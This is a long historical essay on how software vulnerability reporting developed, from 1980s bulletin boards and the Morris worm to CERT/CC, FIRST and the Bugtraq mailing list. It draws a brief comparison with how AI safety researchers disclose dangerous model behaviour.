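# How hackers, vendors and governments built software vulnerability reporting, and what AI safety can learn from it

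## Software flaws, their finders and the dispute over publishing them

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone break its security, for instance to read another person's files or run commands on another person's machine. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Vulnerability reporting is the practice by which people who find vulnerabilities tell those who can fix the software or protect themselves. The practice is now ordinary, and the US standards agency NIST, in its *Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (2023), called such reports one of the best ways for developers to learn of problems in their products. But for much of the 1990s, many software companies treated them as a nuisance or a threat. The institutions that changed this began to develop in 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines on the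 early internet. People outside the software industry built many of these institutions or forced their creation.

People who found software flaws quarrelled over publishing them, both with each other and with vendors, the companies or projects that make the software and can fix it. A precise description of a flaw helps administrators close it but also helps intruders use it, and nobody can send the description privately to every administrator who needs it. Researchers who find dangerous behaviour in AI models now face a similar dispute.

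In this history, an outsider is a person with no contract, commission or other formal standing with the vendor or the state, and no right to an answer from either. The term refers only to position, not to skill or character, and several of the outsiders in this history later took salaried jobs that ended that status. Infrastructure means shared services that others come to depend on, such as a mailing list, a catalogue of flaws or an office that takes calls during an attack.

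### From discovery to installation

In an invented example, a company called Halden sells Postrider, a program that receives an organisation's email. Its programmers set aside 256 characters of memory for a sender's name but forgot to check whether each name fits. Ines, a student who looks after a few machines for her department, sends her own copy a name of 5,000 characters, and the program crashes. The extra characters overwrote neighbouring memory, where the program keeps the address of the instruction it will run next. Over a weekend, she works out which characters land on that address, and by changing them she can make the server run a command she has chosen. The missing check is a vulnerability, and the message she wrote to take advantage of it is an exploit.

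At this point secrecy benefits anyone who wants to use or sell the flaw, as well as Halden, which can keep selling Postrider as safe. *PACE* (2013), a paper on extracting security news from text, lists non-disclosure among a finder's choices, meaning that neither the vendor nor the public learns of the flaw until someone attacks with it or a second researcher happens to find it. Publicity would help Halden's customers if they could act on it, for example by blocking long names before they reach the server.

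How much silence harms those customers depends on whether an intruder found the flaw before Ines did, and she has no way to know. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a study in which Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. Eighteen cases are too few to show much about how common such attacks are, but in these cases silence had not kept attackers out.

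Ines decides to write to Halden. Her first difficulty may be finding the right address. Five agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain addressed this problem in July 2026 in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. According to TechInformed's summary of the guidance, reports sent through ordinary customer support may be overlooked, undervalued or accidentally disclosed. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 65 per cent of the hackers surveyed had at some time kept a vulnerability to themselves because they saw no clear way to report it. Bugcrowd sells reporting channels, so it has an interest in that result, but the agencies evidently see the same gap.

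If Halden replies, the two sides may agree to an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the vulnerability keeps it secret. Users benefit from the embargo only while Halden is working on a fix, since most of them could do little with news of a hole they cannot close, but Halden benefits either way. Ines can put pressure on Halden only through the prospect of publication, and she has to judge when to do so from outside the company. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on disclosure policy, described maintainers overwhelmed by the volume of reports that AI now makes possible, so a silent vendor may be overwhelmed rather than stalling. Other companies may also have copied Postrider's code into their own products and would need to know too, but telling each one makes a leak more likely and gives those who know a head start over everyone else.

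Six weeks later Halden has a version that refuses long names. Releasing it can reveal the flaw, because a skilled reader can compare the old program with the new one, notice the added check and work out what it is for. Vendors therefore tend to release the fix and announce the flaw at about the same time. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) gives the dates for a real mail server, Apache James, whose developers released a corrected version on 19 October 2017 and announced it as a security release late that evening. In that paper, the fix came before disclosure for 86 per cent of vulnerabilities and after it for 6 per cent, while about 2 per cent had no fix.

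Halden then issues an advisory, a published notice that describes a vulnerability and how to guard against it. The advisory could be one line stating that versions before 4.3 mishandle sender names and that users should install 4.3. Ines would rather it also explain how the flaw works, and perhaps include the exploit. Those details would let administrators test whether a server is open to attack and whether the fix works, and they would earn Ines credit for clever work. But they would also let someone with little skill attack every server still running the old version.

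Evidence supports this fear. In the study by Bilge and Dumitraş, the volume of attacks rose by up to a hundred-thousandfold once the vulnerabilities were public. The figure includes failed attacks, however, and publication also let defenders start protecting themselves. Most published flaws never acquire a public exploit. Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 catalogued vulnerabilities and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4 per cent. Where such code did appear, the median delay was two days and the mean 91, so it often appeared before a cautious organisation would have finished testing the fix.

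Installing the fix is the last step, and it is up to thousands of people who have never heard of Ines. A bank may test the new version for weeks, and a small school may have nobody to install it. An early, detailed advisory helps users who update quickly, but slow updaters are better off with a late, vague one. Public records don't show when fixes were installed, because each organisation keeps its own dates. People have argued for decades about how long vendors should get to fix a flaw, with very little public data on how long fixes take. For 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated fix in 15.7 per cent of cases and never found the date on which the vendor first heard of the flaw.

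The main positions in the dispute differ on when Ines may publish the flaw she found. Under full disclosure, she publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, earlier called responsible disclosure, she tells Halden first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure, often through an intermediary between finder and vendor, as today's de facto practice. It also describes an older practice, direct disclosure, in which finder and vendor negotiate privately and might not tell anyone else.

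Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* recounts how supporters of full disclosure argued that the underground already knew the methods of attack and that publication let administrators catch up. Supporters also expected public pressure to make vendors fix flaws. Opponents answered that publication armed attackers, and some called the pressure extortion. Whether publishing a particular flaw is wise depends largely on whether attackers already know about it and whether the vendor would repair it without pressure. Finders usually know neither when they have to choose, which is partly why the two camps ended up negotiating general rules.

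### Bulletin boards, Phrack and the law

In the 1980s many people who found software flaws told each other rather than the vendor or the public. They did so on bulletin boards, which were personal computers with modems that callers dialled to leave messages and copy files. The best contemporary account is *The Social Organization of the Computer Underground* (Meyer, 1989), by a sociology student at Northern Illinois University. Meyer gathered messages from several hundred boards, mostly over the seventeen months to April 1989. He distinguished hackers, who broke into computers, from "phreaks", who explored the telephone network and often used it without paying, and from pirates, who copied commercial software.

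An underground board usually belonged to one person, who ran it from a spare bedroom, paid most or all of the costs and decided who got an account. Boards commonly lasted one to eighteen months. One board, arguably the busiest hacking board in the country, had 167 users and a thousand calls a month. It closed suddenly when its operator lost his job.

Getting onto a board took some cultural knowledge. A newcomer was supposed to give a pseudonym, or handle, and a false telephone number, and a caller who typed a real name made the operator suspicious. These customs were meant to keep out the police, but they also kept out anyone else who hadn't learned them. Some defenders still got in. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes system administrators who lurked on the same boards to learn how to protect their users.

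Phrack, a free newsletter of text files first issued in 1985, gave this scattered scene something like a common press. Its name combined "phreak" and "hack". The editors put out an issue whenever they had about nine acceptable articles, and had published 27 issues by the time Meyer finished his study. They ran technical instructions and a news section on hackers the police had caught.

Meyer concluded that there were probably no more than a hundred bulletin boards for hackers and phreaks, of which fewer than ten attracted knowledgeable users. He based this on a list he compiled by asking active hackers and copying the directories that boards kept, though he could have missed the most secretive ones. Outside estimates were higher. John Maxfield, a security consultant, spoke on the radio of "thousands" of boards. Meyer also found that intruders generally avoided destroying data, because damage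 would draw attention and they would lose the account.

Lawmakers relied on more alarming examples. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) dwelt on the "414 Gang", adolescents who broke into a computer at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 1983. They gained access to the radiation records of 6,000 patients and could have altered the doses, though the committee did not allege that they did. The committee also warned of "pirate bulletin boards" that it believed existed solely to trade passwords.

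The US Congress passed a first, narrow computer crime statute in 1984 and widened it with the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986*. The act made trespass in a federal government computer an offence in itself. It also outlawed trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, and breaking into a "Federal interest computer" and causing at least $1,000 of loss by altering data or blocking the computer's proper use. That last offence carried up to five years in prison, or ten for a repeat. "Federal interest computer" covered computers used by banks and the government, and also any computer in an offence that involved machines in more than one state, which a long-distance call could easily satisfy.

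Ines is legally safe while she crashes her own copy of Postrider, but she may be committing a federal crime if she tries the same message on a stranger's server to see whether the flaw is real. The Act exempts the authorised work of police and intelligence agencies, but not a researcher acting in good faith, even if she intends to report what she finds. The Senate Judiciary Committee left federal employees who snooped within their own departments to administrative discipline, and said the trespass offence was needed to protect government computers from "outsiders". It also agreed that private industry and individual users bore the main responsibility for controlling computer crime. The Act placed no duty on the companies that wrote the software.

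In May 1990 the Secret Service led Operation Sundevil, a national sweep in which agents carried out 27 search warrants, made three arrests and seized bulletin boards. More arrests followed in later years. According to Goerzen and Coleman, by the mid-1990s the arrests and hostile press coverage had pushed some hackers to stop keeping flaws to themselves and notify vendors. In their account, vendors often dismissed the flaws as "theoretical", and some hackers then published them.

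### Black, white and grey hats

Hackers who wanted to be heard, and later hired, needed to distinguish themselves from the criminals reported in newspapers, so they borrowed labels from the hats in old Western films. A black hat breaks into systems or writes exploits without regard to the law. A white hat works with permission, or at least in conversation with vendors. Grey hats fall between the two, for example by probing a system without permission to expose its weakness. Goerzen and Coleman write in *Wearing Many Hats* that the colours expressed a person's willingness to work inside or outside the law. Their history draws on archives and dozens of interviews, many with people who had themselves gone from hacking to security jobs and had reason to remember the change favourably. Adam Shostack, a security specialist who was there for much of this history, vouched for their account in a post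 on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

A hat colour describes a hacker's relation to the law, but people read it as describing whom the work protects. Ines is a white hat while she waits for Halden. If Halden stalls for a year and she publishes, many would call her a grey hat or worse, although her users may be better off. The colours also hid some odd alliances. In the early 2000s an "anti-security" movement held that only underground hackers should know of exploits, a view that Goerzen and Coleman call technocratic, even aristocratic. Its members despised the software companies but, like them, disliked publication. A lawful security firm could also sell intrusion tools to a government that used them against dissidents, so the labels did not show whose security the work protected, or against whom.

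### AI safety research and the five questions

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, error or the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. People do this work in four settings. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, employ researchers who can examine those models closely, but the companies have a say in what they publish. University groups publish more freely but can seldom afford to train models of that size. Nonprofits and independent researchers rely largely on grants and donations, and often depend on the laboratories for access. Government institutes have public money and official standing, but may still need a company's agreement to test a model before its release. Someone who discovers how to make a model give dangerous help faces the same choice as Ines, but the vendor may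 not be able to fix the problem by restoring a missing line of code.

Five questions apply to each institution in this history, in both software security and AI safety: who founded it, who paid for it, who controlled it, whom it shut out and what became of it. The first three need separate answers because the founder of a shared service is often not the person paying for it ten years later, and neither may have the power to change its rules or close it. A typical underground bulletin board of the 1980s, however, was founded, paid for and controlled by the hobbyist who owned the computer. It shut out the police and anyone who did not know to give a false name. When the hobbyist lost interest or a job, the board closed and its users had to find another.

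## The CERT Coordination Center, a government-funded coordinator

At about 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988, staff at Cornell University noticed a strange program on their computers. By 9 p.m. it had reached more than a dozen major sites. It was the Morris worm, written by Robert Morris, a computer science graduate student at Cornell who seems to have meant it as a harmless experiment. The worm copied itself, often many times on one machine, until the machine could do little else. It did not delete files or send them elsewhere.

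William Scherlis and Stephen Squires worked at DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that sponsored the internet. In *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus* (1988), a memo to the agency's director dated 8 November, they described the worm's four ways of getting into computers. Sendmail, a widely used mail program, had been released with a debugging feature still switched on, which ran certain messages as commands. Fingerd, which answered queries about a machine's users, didn't check the length of its input, the same flaw as in Ines's Postrider. The worm also guessed passwords, trying dictionary words, variations on users' names and a list of its own. Once inside a local network, it could use RSH, which let users of one machine access others that trusted it without entering a password.

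Programmers at Berkeley posted a first repair for sendmail at about six on Thursday morning, and the network was largely clean within 48 hours. Distributing the repair was harder. Many sites had disconnected from the network to keep the worm out, which also cut them off from news of how to stop it. A warning posted from Harvard before dawn on Thursday took 26 hours to reach MIT, according to a chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of the teams that respond to such attacks, describes programmers wondering whether a patch was really a virus, and how they could know that they were talking to MIT. They coped largely because many already knew each other.

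Nobody knows how many machines the worm hit. A thousand is a fair minimum, and anything near 9,000 is a guess. Scherlis and Squires wrote of more than a thousand by midnight on the first night, but in the Pentagon's chronology the total didn't reach about a thousand until four in the morning. Druffel (2017), in *A Technical History of the SEI*, gives 10 per cent of a network of more than 88,000 computers, or nearly 9,000, and cites a magazine article written for the worm's twentieth anniversary. Carnegie Mellon University had already used the same percentage in a 2003 press statement, but neither source explains how anyone arrived at it. Counting would have been difficult because the worm erased its files from the disk once it was running, and many sites switched their machines off.

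### A hotline in Pittsburgh

Scherlis and Squires ended their memo with a plan for a National Computer Infection Action Team. Generals and admirals would sit at the top to give it authority. Elite systems programmers from industry, government and universities would do the work in rotation, and appointment would be a mark of distinction. The team would have a free telephone number and a back-up computer that members could dial into if the internet failed.

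On the day they sent it, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to review the attack. The recommendations from that meeting also included a central place where site managers could report problems and get solutions, which the NSA and the standards agency NIST would jointly support. They included the awkward admission that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government staff, had beaten the worm, and that any official scheme would need that network's trust.

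Without waiting for a joint scheme, DARPA asked the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) the week after the worm to propose how to coordinate experts in the next attack. The SEI is a Defense Department-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. The Pentagon's review team met on 14 November. In a report that officials cleared by telephone four days later, the team described the SEI's effort as a prototype already getting under way and recommended it as the model for a larger national centre.

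Larry Druffel, who made the agreement with DARPA's deputy director for the institute, later listed its terms. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) would be a neutral broker outside government, with no regulatory power, and would help other organisations set up similar teams. The plan no longer included the generals. DARPA funded the centre under what Slayton and Clarke call a handshake agreement. CERT/CC was neutral between vendors but not independent of DARPA, which announced that responses to an emergency would follow the agency's own policies (DARPA, 1988).

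The center opened on 6 December 1988 with a handful of people, most of them part-time. Richard Pethia, a manager at the institute, ran it. Mark Zajicek, an engineer with no background in security, answered the telephone, took notes and handed them to someone who understood the problem. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw how this worked and decided she could do it too. She later became a leader in helping other teams start. Few of the staff belonged to the old boy network, so callers had to trust the office rather than the individual staff.

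Some hackers had less reason to trust the centre. Druffel records that the FBI and the Secret Service contributed to the discussions behind its design. Eighteen months later, the Secret Service was seizing bulletin boards in Operation Sundevil. A hacker could still phone the centre to report a flaw, but this would have been reckless if they had found it on somebody else's computer.

### What happened to a report

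Suppose Ines had found her flaw in the early 1990s and phoned CERT/CC because she didn't know whom to write to at Halden. Someone would have answered at any hour, taken down the details and passed them to a technical colleague, who would have judged how serious the flaw was, with outside help if necessary. By March 1990, the centre and its partner teams had more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research, according to Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's own magazine.

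Next, CERT/CC would have told Halden about the flaw, without having to reveal who Ines was. It could also tell any competitor whose product had the same flaw. A student could hardly do either herself. Ines would then have had to wait, because CERT/CC could not compel Halden to write a fix and, before October 2000, did not commit to publishing by any particular date. Once a fix existed, CERT/CC might issue an advisory that left out the exploit, or it might issue nothing. IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes* reported that until 2000 it reserved advisories for flaws it considered particularly serious.

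This caution went back to the first days of the worm. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT quickly turned the worm's code back into readable form, but that version stayed private because many machines were still open to the same attacks. CERT/CC also had no legal powers, so it depended on vendors' willingness to cooperate. Most makers of commercial operating systems did not give customers the source code, the readable text of a program, so in many cases only the vendor's own staff had the skill and access to repair it. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, CERT/CC argued that few people could make good use of exploits compared with the number whom malicious users would harm with them.

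Administrators complained that the advisories came late and were too vague for them to test their own systems, and many believed that CERT/CC was withholding far more than it released. Their frustration helped create Bugtraq, a public mailing list for publishing full details of flaws. CERT/CC had a partial defense, because in 1990 it attributed most of the incidents it handled to weak passwords and to sites that had not installed available fixes. Earlier or fuller notices would have done little for those sites, and a published exploit would have hurt them. But CERT/CC's caseload included only incidents that people had noticed and chosen to report, and intrusions that used flaws no one else knew about were the least likely to be among them.

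### FIRST and the limits of personal trust

DARPA had intended CERT/CC to serve researchers on the internet and to be a prototype for teams on other networks. From the summer of 1989, CERT/CC and NIST held invitation-only workshops for people who might run such teams. Seventy-nine people registered for the first, from companies such as IBM and AT&T and from the armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. A few months later a second worm, WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), spread through a separate network, DECnet. Analysts at different sites each made small errors in describing it, so they did not realise they all had the same worm.

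In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the "CERT System" to share what they knew. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies. The name implied that CERT/CC ran the group from Pittsburgh, so in 1992 it became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. An existing member had to nominate each newcomer, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve. Applicants described whom they served, how to reach them and how they kept messages secure. Members came to trust each other mostly through closed technical meetings, which ended with dinner at a local restaurant.

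Governments did not always pay for the new teams. In 1992, hackers used three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. The universities had reason to worry, because NASA subsidised the country's network connection. They asked the Australian government for money to start a response team, and it refused. They started one anyway in March 1993, with very little money and a lot of help from CERT/CC, and it became AusCERT, the national team. CERT/CC helped partly out of self-interest, since hackers abroad were attacking American networks and somebody local had to stop them.

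By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 42 of them American, and companies had become the largest group, at 39 per cent. A task force on the forum's future worried that commercial teams would find it hard to share information with competitors, or would have promised confidentiality to paying customers. Slayton and Clarke think this fear faded, partly because so many of the early leaders went into business. The task force also worried that people who had never met could not vouch for each other, and that worry lasted longer.

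Several members tried writing standards. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found the response team for Germany's academic network, and Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC were among the chairs of a working group that published RFC 2350 in 1998. It sets out what a response team should tell the public about itself: whom it serves, on whose authority, which incidents it handles and how to contact it securely. A handbook followed that December. But when the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect its members' reports into a summary of what the virus was doing worldwide, and Kossakowski remembered that "most of the global map was blank".

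A standard describes how a team should behave, but somebody has to check whether it does and pay for the checking. European teams first tried a central office called EuroCERT. TERENA, the association of Europe's research networks, funded it from 1997, and the British academic network ran it. Some national teams found it too "top-down" and thought it competed with them. EuroCERT closed in September 1999, when its money was about to run out and its main operator left for a job at Cisco.

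The replacement, Trusted Introducer, began a year later and did much less. It kept a list of legitimate teams and, for a fee, checked whether a team followed the published practices. It charged a further annual fee to keep the entry current. TERENA paid the initial fees of academic teams but not those of governments or companies. By the end of 2001 the service had listed 55 teams and accredited eight, and by 2006 it had accredited 48. Eventually members' fees covered its costs. Kossakowski and a Dutch colleague, Don Stikvoort, had helped write the standards and then written the report that recommended the service. Their companies submitted the only bid to run it. TERENA kept a review board and reopened the bidding from time to time, but the two companies still held the contract in 2020.

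Asian and Pacific teams, whose countries differed more in wealth, set up their own forum in 2003 and charged no membership fee. A steering committee vetted applicants, mostly from documents, and the Japanese team in effect bore the cost.

Slayton and Clarke conclude that these arrangements replaced only part of the personal trust. Teams that had never met could check that a message was genuine, but most exchanges of sensitive data still took place between partners who knew each other. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with seventeen early leaders who built the system, because CERT/CC's archive consists almost entirely of press cuttings and its own publications. Those leaders do not sound complacent, however. Members of FIRST joked that they trusted a team only as far as they could throw it.

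### A deadline, and early warnings for members who paid

In October 2000 CERT/CC stopped letting vendors decide how long the public would wait to learn about a vulnerability. Shawn Hernan, who led its work on vulnerabilities, announced the change on Bugtraq in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000). CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. It might publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing an established standard. It would credit the finder, and it kept its ban on exploit code. Route Fifty (2000) called this "fuller, though not total" disclosure, and reported CERT/CC's view that 45 days was usually enough time but a tough deadline for a large organisation.

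Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". That is true of a flaw that attackers already know about. CERT/CC had kept the right to publish early in such cases, but could do so only if it learned of the attacks. For a flaw that nobody else had found, the 45-day wait did users little harm and gave the vendor a deadline.

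The waiting period also gave CERT/CC private information it could sell. In April 2001 it joined the Electronic Industries Alliance, a federation of trade associations, in launching the Internet Security Alliance, whose founding sponsors included the insurer AIG, Nasdaq and VeriSign. Companies would pay $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, and generally hear of new threats 45 days before the public, according to a press report quoted in *Cashing in on Vaporware*, an attack on the plan. Members had to sign non-disclosure agreements and could be expelled for breaking them.

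CERT/CC made its case for charging businesses in a fact sheet that the US State Department reprinted in International Information Programs' *New Private-Sector Internet Security Alliance Launched* (2001). It said that its government funders at the time were paying for services to themselves, so it could not spend their money on new services for business. These funders were the Defense Information Systems Agency and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Public advisories would stay free and on schedule. The trade federation collected the fees, though part of the money was to pay for extra staff at the institute. The Defense Department and the GSA already received confidential early warnings. Companies could now pay to receive them too, but universities and small firms that could not pay still went without.

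People who found flaws had a further grievance, because they supplied the information without pay. Around the beginning of 2003, Next Generation Security Software, a British firm with eleven employees, stopped reporting flaws to CERT/CC. *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that the firm had learned from a vendor that government departments already knew about six unpatched flaws. Mark Litchfield, one of the firm's founders, complained that others were profiting from its hard work. Jeff Carpenter, a manager at CERT/CC, replied that the policy had been public for more than two years and that the centre was not trying to make money. He also argued that those who run critical systems should sometimes be told first, because everyone else depends on them. That argument supports early warning for a power company or a telephone network, but it does not explain why access should depend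 on paying a fee.

Sharing unpublished reports with more people also created more chances for a leak. On 15 and 16 March 2003, an anonymous member of the Full-Disclosure mailing list posted three unpublished reports of serious flaws, one of them in Kerberos, a widely used system for proving users' identities. In *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* (Fisher, 2003), Hernan confirmed that the text came from messages CERT/CC had sent to vendors and estimated that about 50 vendors had access to all three reports. The leaker, who used an encrypted email service, posted another embargoed report in June under the name Hack4life. It described a flaw in programs that read PDF files and also came from a message to vendors.

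The Kerberos advisory and its patch were officially released two days after the leak. The patch was probably close to ready before the leak, so its quick release is weak evidence for the argument by supporters of full disclosure that exposure gets flaws fixed.

### US-CERT and the centre's later role

By then CERT/CC's workload had outgrown its staff. It recorded six incidents in 1988 and 82,094 in 2002, and it had 26 people in September 2003, according to CRN's *Homeland Security To Partner With CERT*. The Defense Department still provided most of its money. That month the new Department of Homeland Security announced its own team, US-CERT, which would begin as a partnership with CERT/CC. Robert Liscouski, the official in charge, said it would become "the dominant CERT" and promised to cut the government's response time to 30 minutes by the end of 2004. CERT/CC expected about ten more staff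 and a larger budget, though officials would not say how much larger.

At the launch, Mary Ann Davidson, chief security officer of the software company Oracle, said that selling advance information had "tarnished" the Carnegie Mellon team, and asked whether the new team would give everyone equal access. Liscouski answered that the aim was for everyone to learn of vulnerabilities at the same time. Government Executive's *Government unveils computer emergency response team* (2003) recorded the exchange and noted that Davidson seemed satisfied. The government now had its own version of CERT/CC, which the Pentagon had called a prototype fifteen years earlier. In 2004 US-CERT gave its location as Washington and Pittsburgh. By 2009 it mentioned only the Washington area and described itself as independent of the other organisations that used the CERT name.

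CERT/CC did not shrink when the government took over part of its job. The Software Engineering Institute had already built a wider CERT programme around it, covering secure programming, malicious code and threats from employees, and counted more than 200 professionals there by the time Pethia stepped down in 2016. The centre still takes reports from finders who cannot reach a vendor or do not want to deal with one, and some of these reports now concern AI systems. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* on its website still sets the limit at 45 days, in almost the same words as Hernan's message of 2000. CERT/CC tells vendors that it usually counts those days from its first attempt to contact them, so a company gains no time by failing to reply.

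## Bugtraq, a public list for publishing flaws

On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list for discussing security holes in Unix, a family of operating systems common on internet servers. Anyone could join, and at first nobody checked messages before they went out to subscribers. Bugtraq's welcome message (1995) gave the list's purpose as detailed discussion of holes: "what they are, how to exploit, and what to do to fix them". Breaking into systems was off topic. Members were responsible for what they posted and could object if somebody reprinted it elsewhere.

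Bugtraq's messages were public, so hackers had no need to steal them. An earlier list on the same subject, Zardoz, was semi-private. Neil Gorsuch ran it from 1989 to 1991 and approved subscribers one at a time, mostly people who could show that they administered a machine. Hackers repeatedly targeted its archives, and copies of its messages circulated underground. The vetting excluded ordinary users without keeping the details from intruders.

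### The xterm exchange

The first message in Bugtraq's archive dates from 16 November 1993 and concerns xterm, a program that opens a terminal window on a Unix machine. Five days earlier, CERT/CC had issued an advisory about xterm, CA-93:17. Xterm could log a session to a file, and on many machines it ran with the powers of root, the administrator's account, no matter who had started it. A flaw in the logging function let an ordinary user create files or change any existing one, and so become root. CERT/CC explained how to check whether a copy of xterm could log sessions and ran as root, and recommended installing a patched version or removing the logging code, but it did not explain how the attack worked.

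Peter Shipley, a hacker who wrote from the domain dis.org, posted the missing commands. He introduced them with a single line saying that the flaw in the advisory "can be exploited with" them. Brian Bartholomew (1993) replied within three hours from a University of Florida address. He thanked Shipley for leaving out the "legal noise" and wondered whether people could write such posts so that others could put them directly into an automated testing system.

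An hour after Shipley's post, Dave Hayes of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory asked in *Xterm security hole* (1993) whether he had to disable logging altogether. Some of his colleagues used it, and he could not tell exactly what the problem was. The advisory warned that turning logging back on after the patch left a variation of the flaw open, but Hayes could not judge how much that mattered without knowing how the attack worked.

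Others ran the commands on their own machines. Niko Makila, writing from Finland, found that on some systems the commands could create files but not change existing ones. Patrick Allen (1993), at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, tried them on several Hewlett-Packard computers and could write only where he already had permission. He asked if he had missed something. Dave Goldberg (1993) of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, did not find the flaw on machines from MIPS and asked whether it was new. About four hours later, Shipley (1993) answered that it was not new and that he had tested it on an older version at work.

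These tests filled a gap in CERT/CC's advisory, whose attached list of seven suppliers and their patches left out Hewlett-Packard and MIPS. The Dutch response team reprinted the list in Ritzen's *Xterm Loging vulnerability* (1993). The list did include information that subscribers could not have found by testing, such as Sun's warning that one of its own patches, issued the previous December, could introduce the flaw. But the tests also let any student with an account on an unpatched university machine take it over by typing in Shipley's commands. The archive does not show whether anyone did.

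By 22 November, Bugtraq's archive (1993) held 34 messages, including one from a Sun employee and several about a break-in at a regional network. A few subscribers asked where they could get CERT advisories, so at this stage they were using Bugtraq alongside CERT/CC. A year later, Michael Neuman (1994), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asked the list for details of six advisories dating back to 1990. He wanted to test whether the old flaws had returned in newer systems, but the advisories were "too vague". In 1997, when someone on a network operators' list asked how to get CERT's mailings, James Rishaw (1997) told her to join Bugtraq and get the same information three weeks earlier.

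### Hackers as researchers

Goerzen and Coleman call Bugtraq a "trading zone" between the underground and the people who worked openly on security. A hacker could offer an exploit and get test results, corrections and a reputation in return. They say this trade helped to turn "hacker" from a word for a criminal into a word for someone with a particular skill, and that it also produced the "security researcher", who would take knowledge from anybody. They point to the addresses in the archive, where NASA and MITRE appear beside hackers' private domains, and to Bartholomew's thanks to Shipley. One person they interviewed had begun using a given name alongside the old handles to take credit for the work and get a job in the industry.

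The addresses show that these groups talked to each other, but they don't reliably show who was an outsider. Shipley wrote from a hacker's domain, yet he had tested the flaw at TRW, the defence contractor where he worked. Bartholomew wrote from a university and signed as a former member of its mathematics department. Some of the people the list supposedly brought together may already have belonged to more than one of these groups. Stephen Shepherd, who was less enthusiastic about the practice, provides better support in *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2003), a paper for the SANS Institute. He observed that public credit gave hackers and security firms a reason to publicise flaws, because it validated their skills and services. He added that this often helped black hats as well.

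Subscribers also used the list to shame vendors, especially Microsoft. By 1997, flaws in Microsoft's software took up so much of Bugtraq that a consultant, Russ Cooper, started a separate list for them.

### Noise, and a moderator

In October 1994 somebody sent the list what looked like credit card numbers, with names and expiry dates, and a subscriber called for a moderator. Others feared censorship. Andrew Hughes (1994) argued that anyone who wanted a moderated list was free to set one up. Quentin Fennessy (1994), at the semiconductor consortium Sematech, objected that a moderator who was on holiday or busy would delay useful messages, such as a recent comment on a hole in sendmail.

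After a time away, Chasin told the list's 2,000 members in *FROM THE MODERATOR* (1994) that posting card numbers, passwords or stolen source code broke the charter, and that he would start moderating if the noise continued. It continued, and in February 1995 he threatened, in *Message from the moderator* (1995), to ban an offender's entire domain. By May the list had 2,500 subscribers. In *From the moderator* (1995), he announced that he had removed 43 of them in two days and confirmed that exploit programs were welcome. Nobody had elected Chasin, and the people he removed had nowhere to appeal.

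On 5 June he began approving each message before it went out. In *MESSAGE FROM MODERATOR* (1995), he blamed the "ridiculous amount of noise" and promised to stop if the traffic improved. According to Goerzen and Coleman, moderation later served other purposes too, such as keeping out card numbers and exploits with hidden malicious code. D. J. Bernstein set up a competing list for free software and promised contributors that it would be more responsive than Bugtraq.

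Chasin ran the list in his spare time, on other people's machines. A small internet provider distributed the messages, and in December 1994 an administrator there, who signed as Kevin (1994), reported more than 40,000 undelivered emails. Chasin's site was down and nobody had heard from him for a while. NetSpace, a project at Brown University, took over the distribution the following June. Three weeks later Chasin wrote, in *Bugtraq stalled* (1995), "I was gone and the list broke." Most of the messages sent while it was broken were lost.

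Elias Levy, known as Aleph One, became moderator in 1996. That year he also published an article in Phrack that explained, step by step, how to exploit the kind of flaw Ines found in Postrider, and exploits modelled on it soon flooded Bugtraq. In an interview with Network Command (1999), he said moderating took one or two hours a day on top of a job, and promised to keep the list free for as long as he could. By February 2000, Bugtraq had grown to over 40,000 subscribers. Fennessy had been right about holidays, though. When Levy took one in August 1997, his stand-in approved nothing and the list was silent for several days.

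### The case for full disclosure and the case against

By 2000 security professionals were openly debating Bugtraq's practice of publishing flaws. Much of the debate appeared in the magazine of USENIX, an association of programmers and system administrators. In a 1999 article for USENIX, Jeremy Rauch of the security company SecurityFocus had argued for disclosure. He reasoned that if one person has found a flaw, somebody else probably has too, so an administrator is better off knowing about an unpatched hole than being unknowingly exposed to it.

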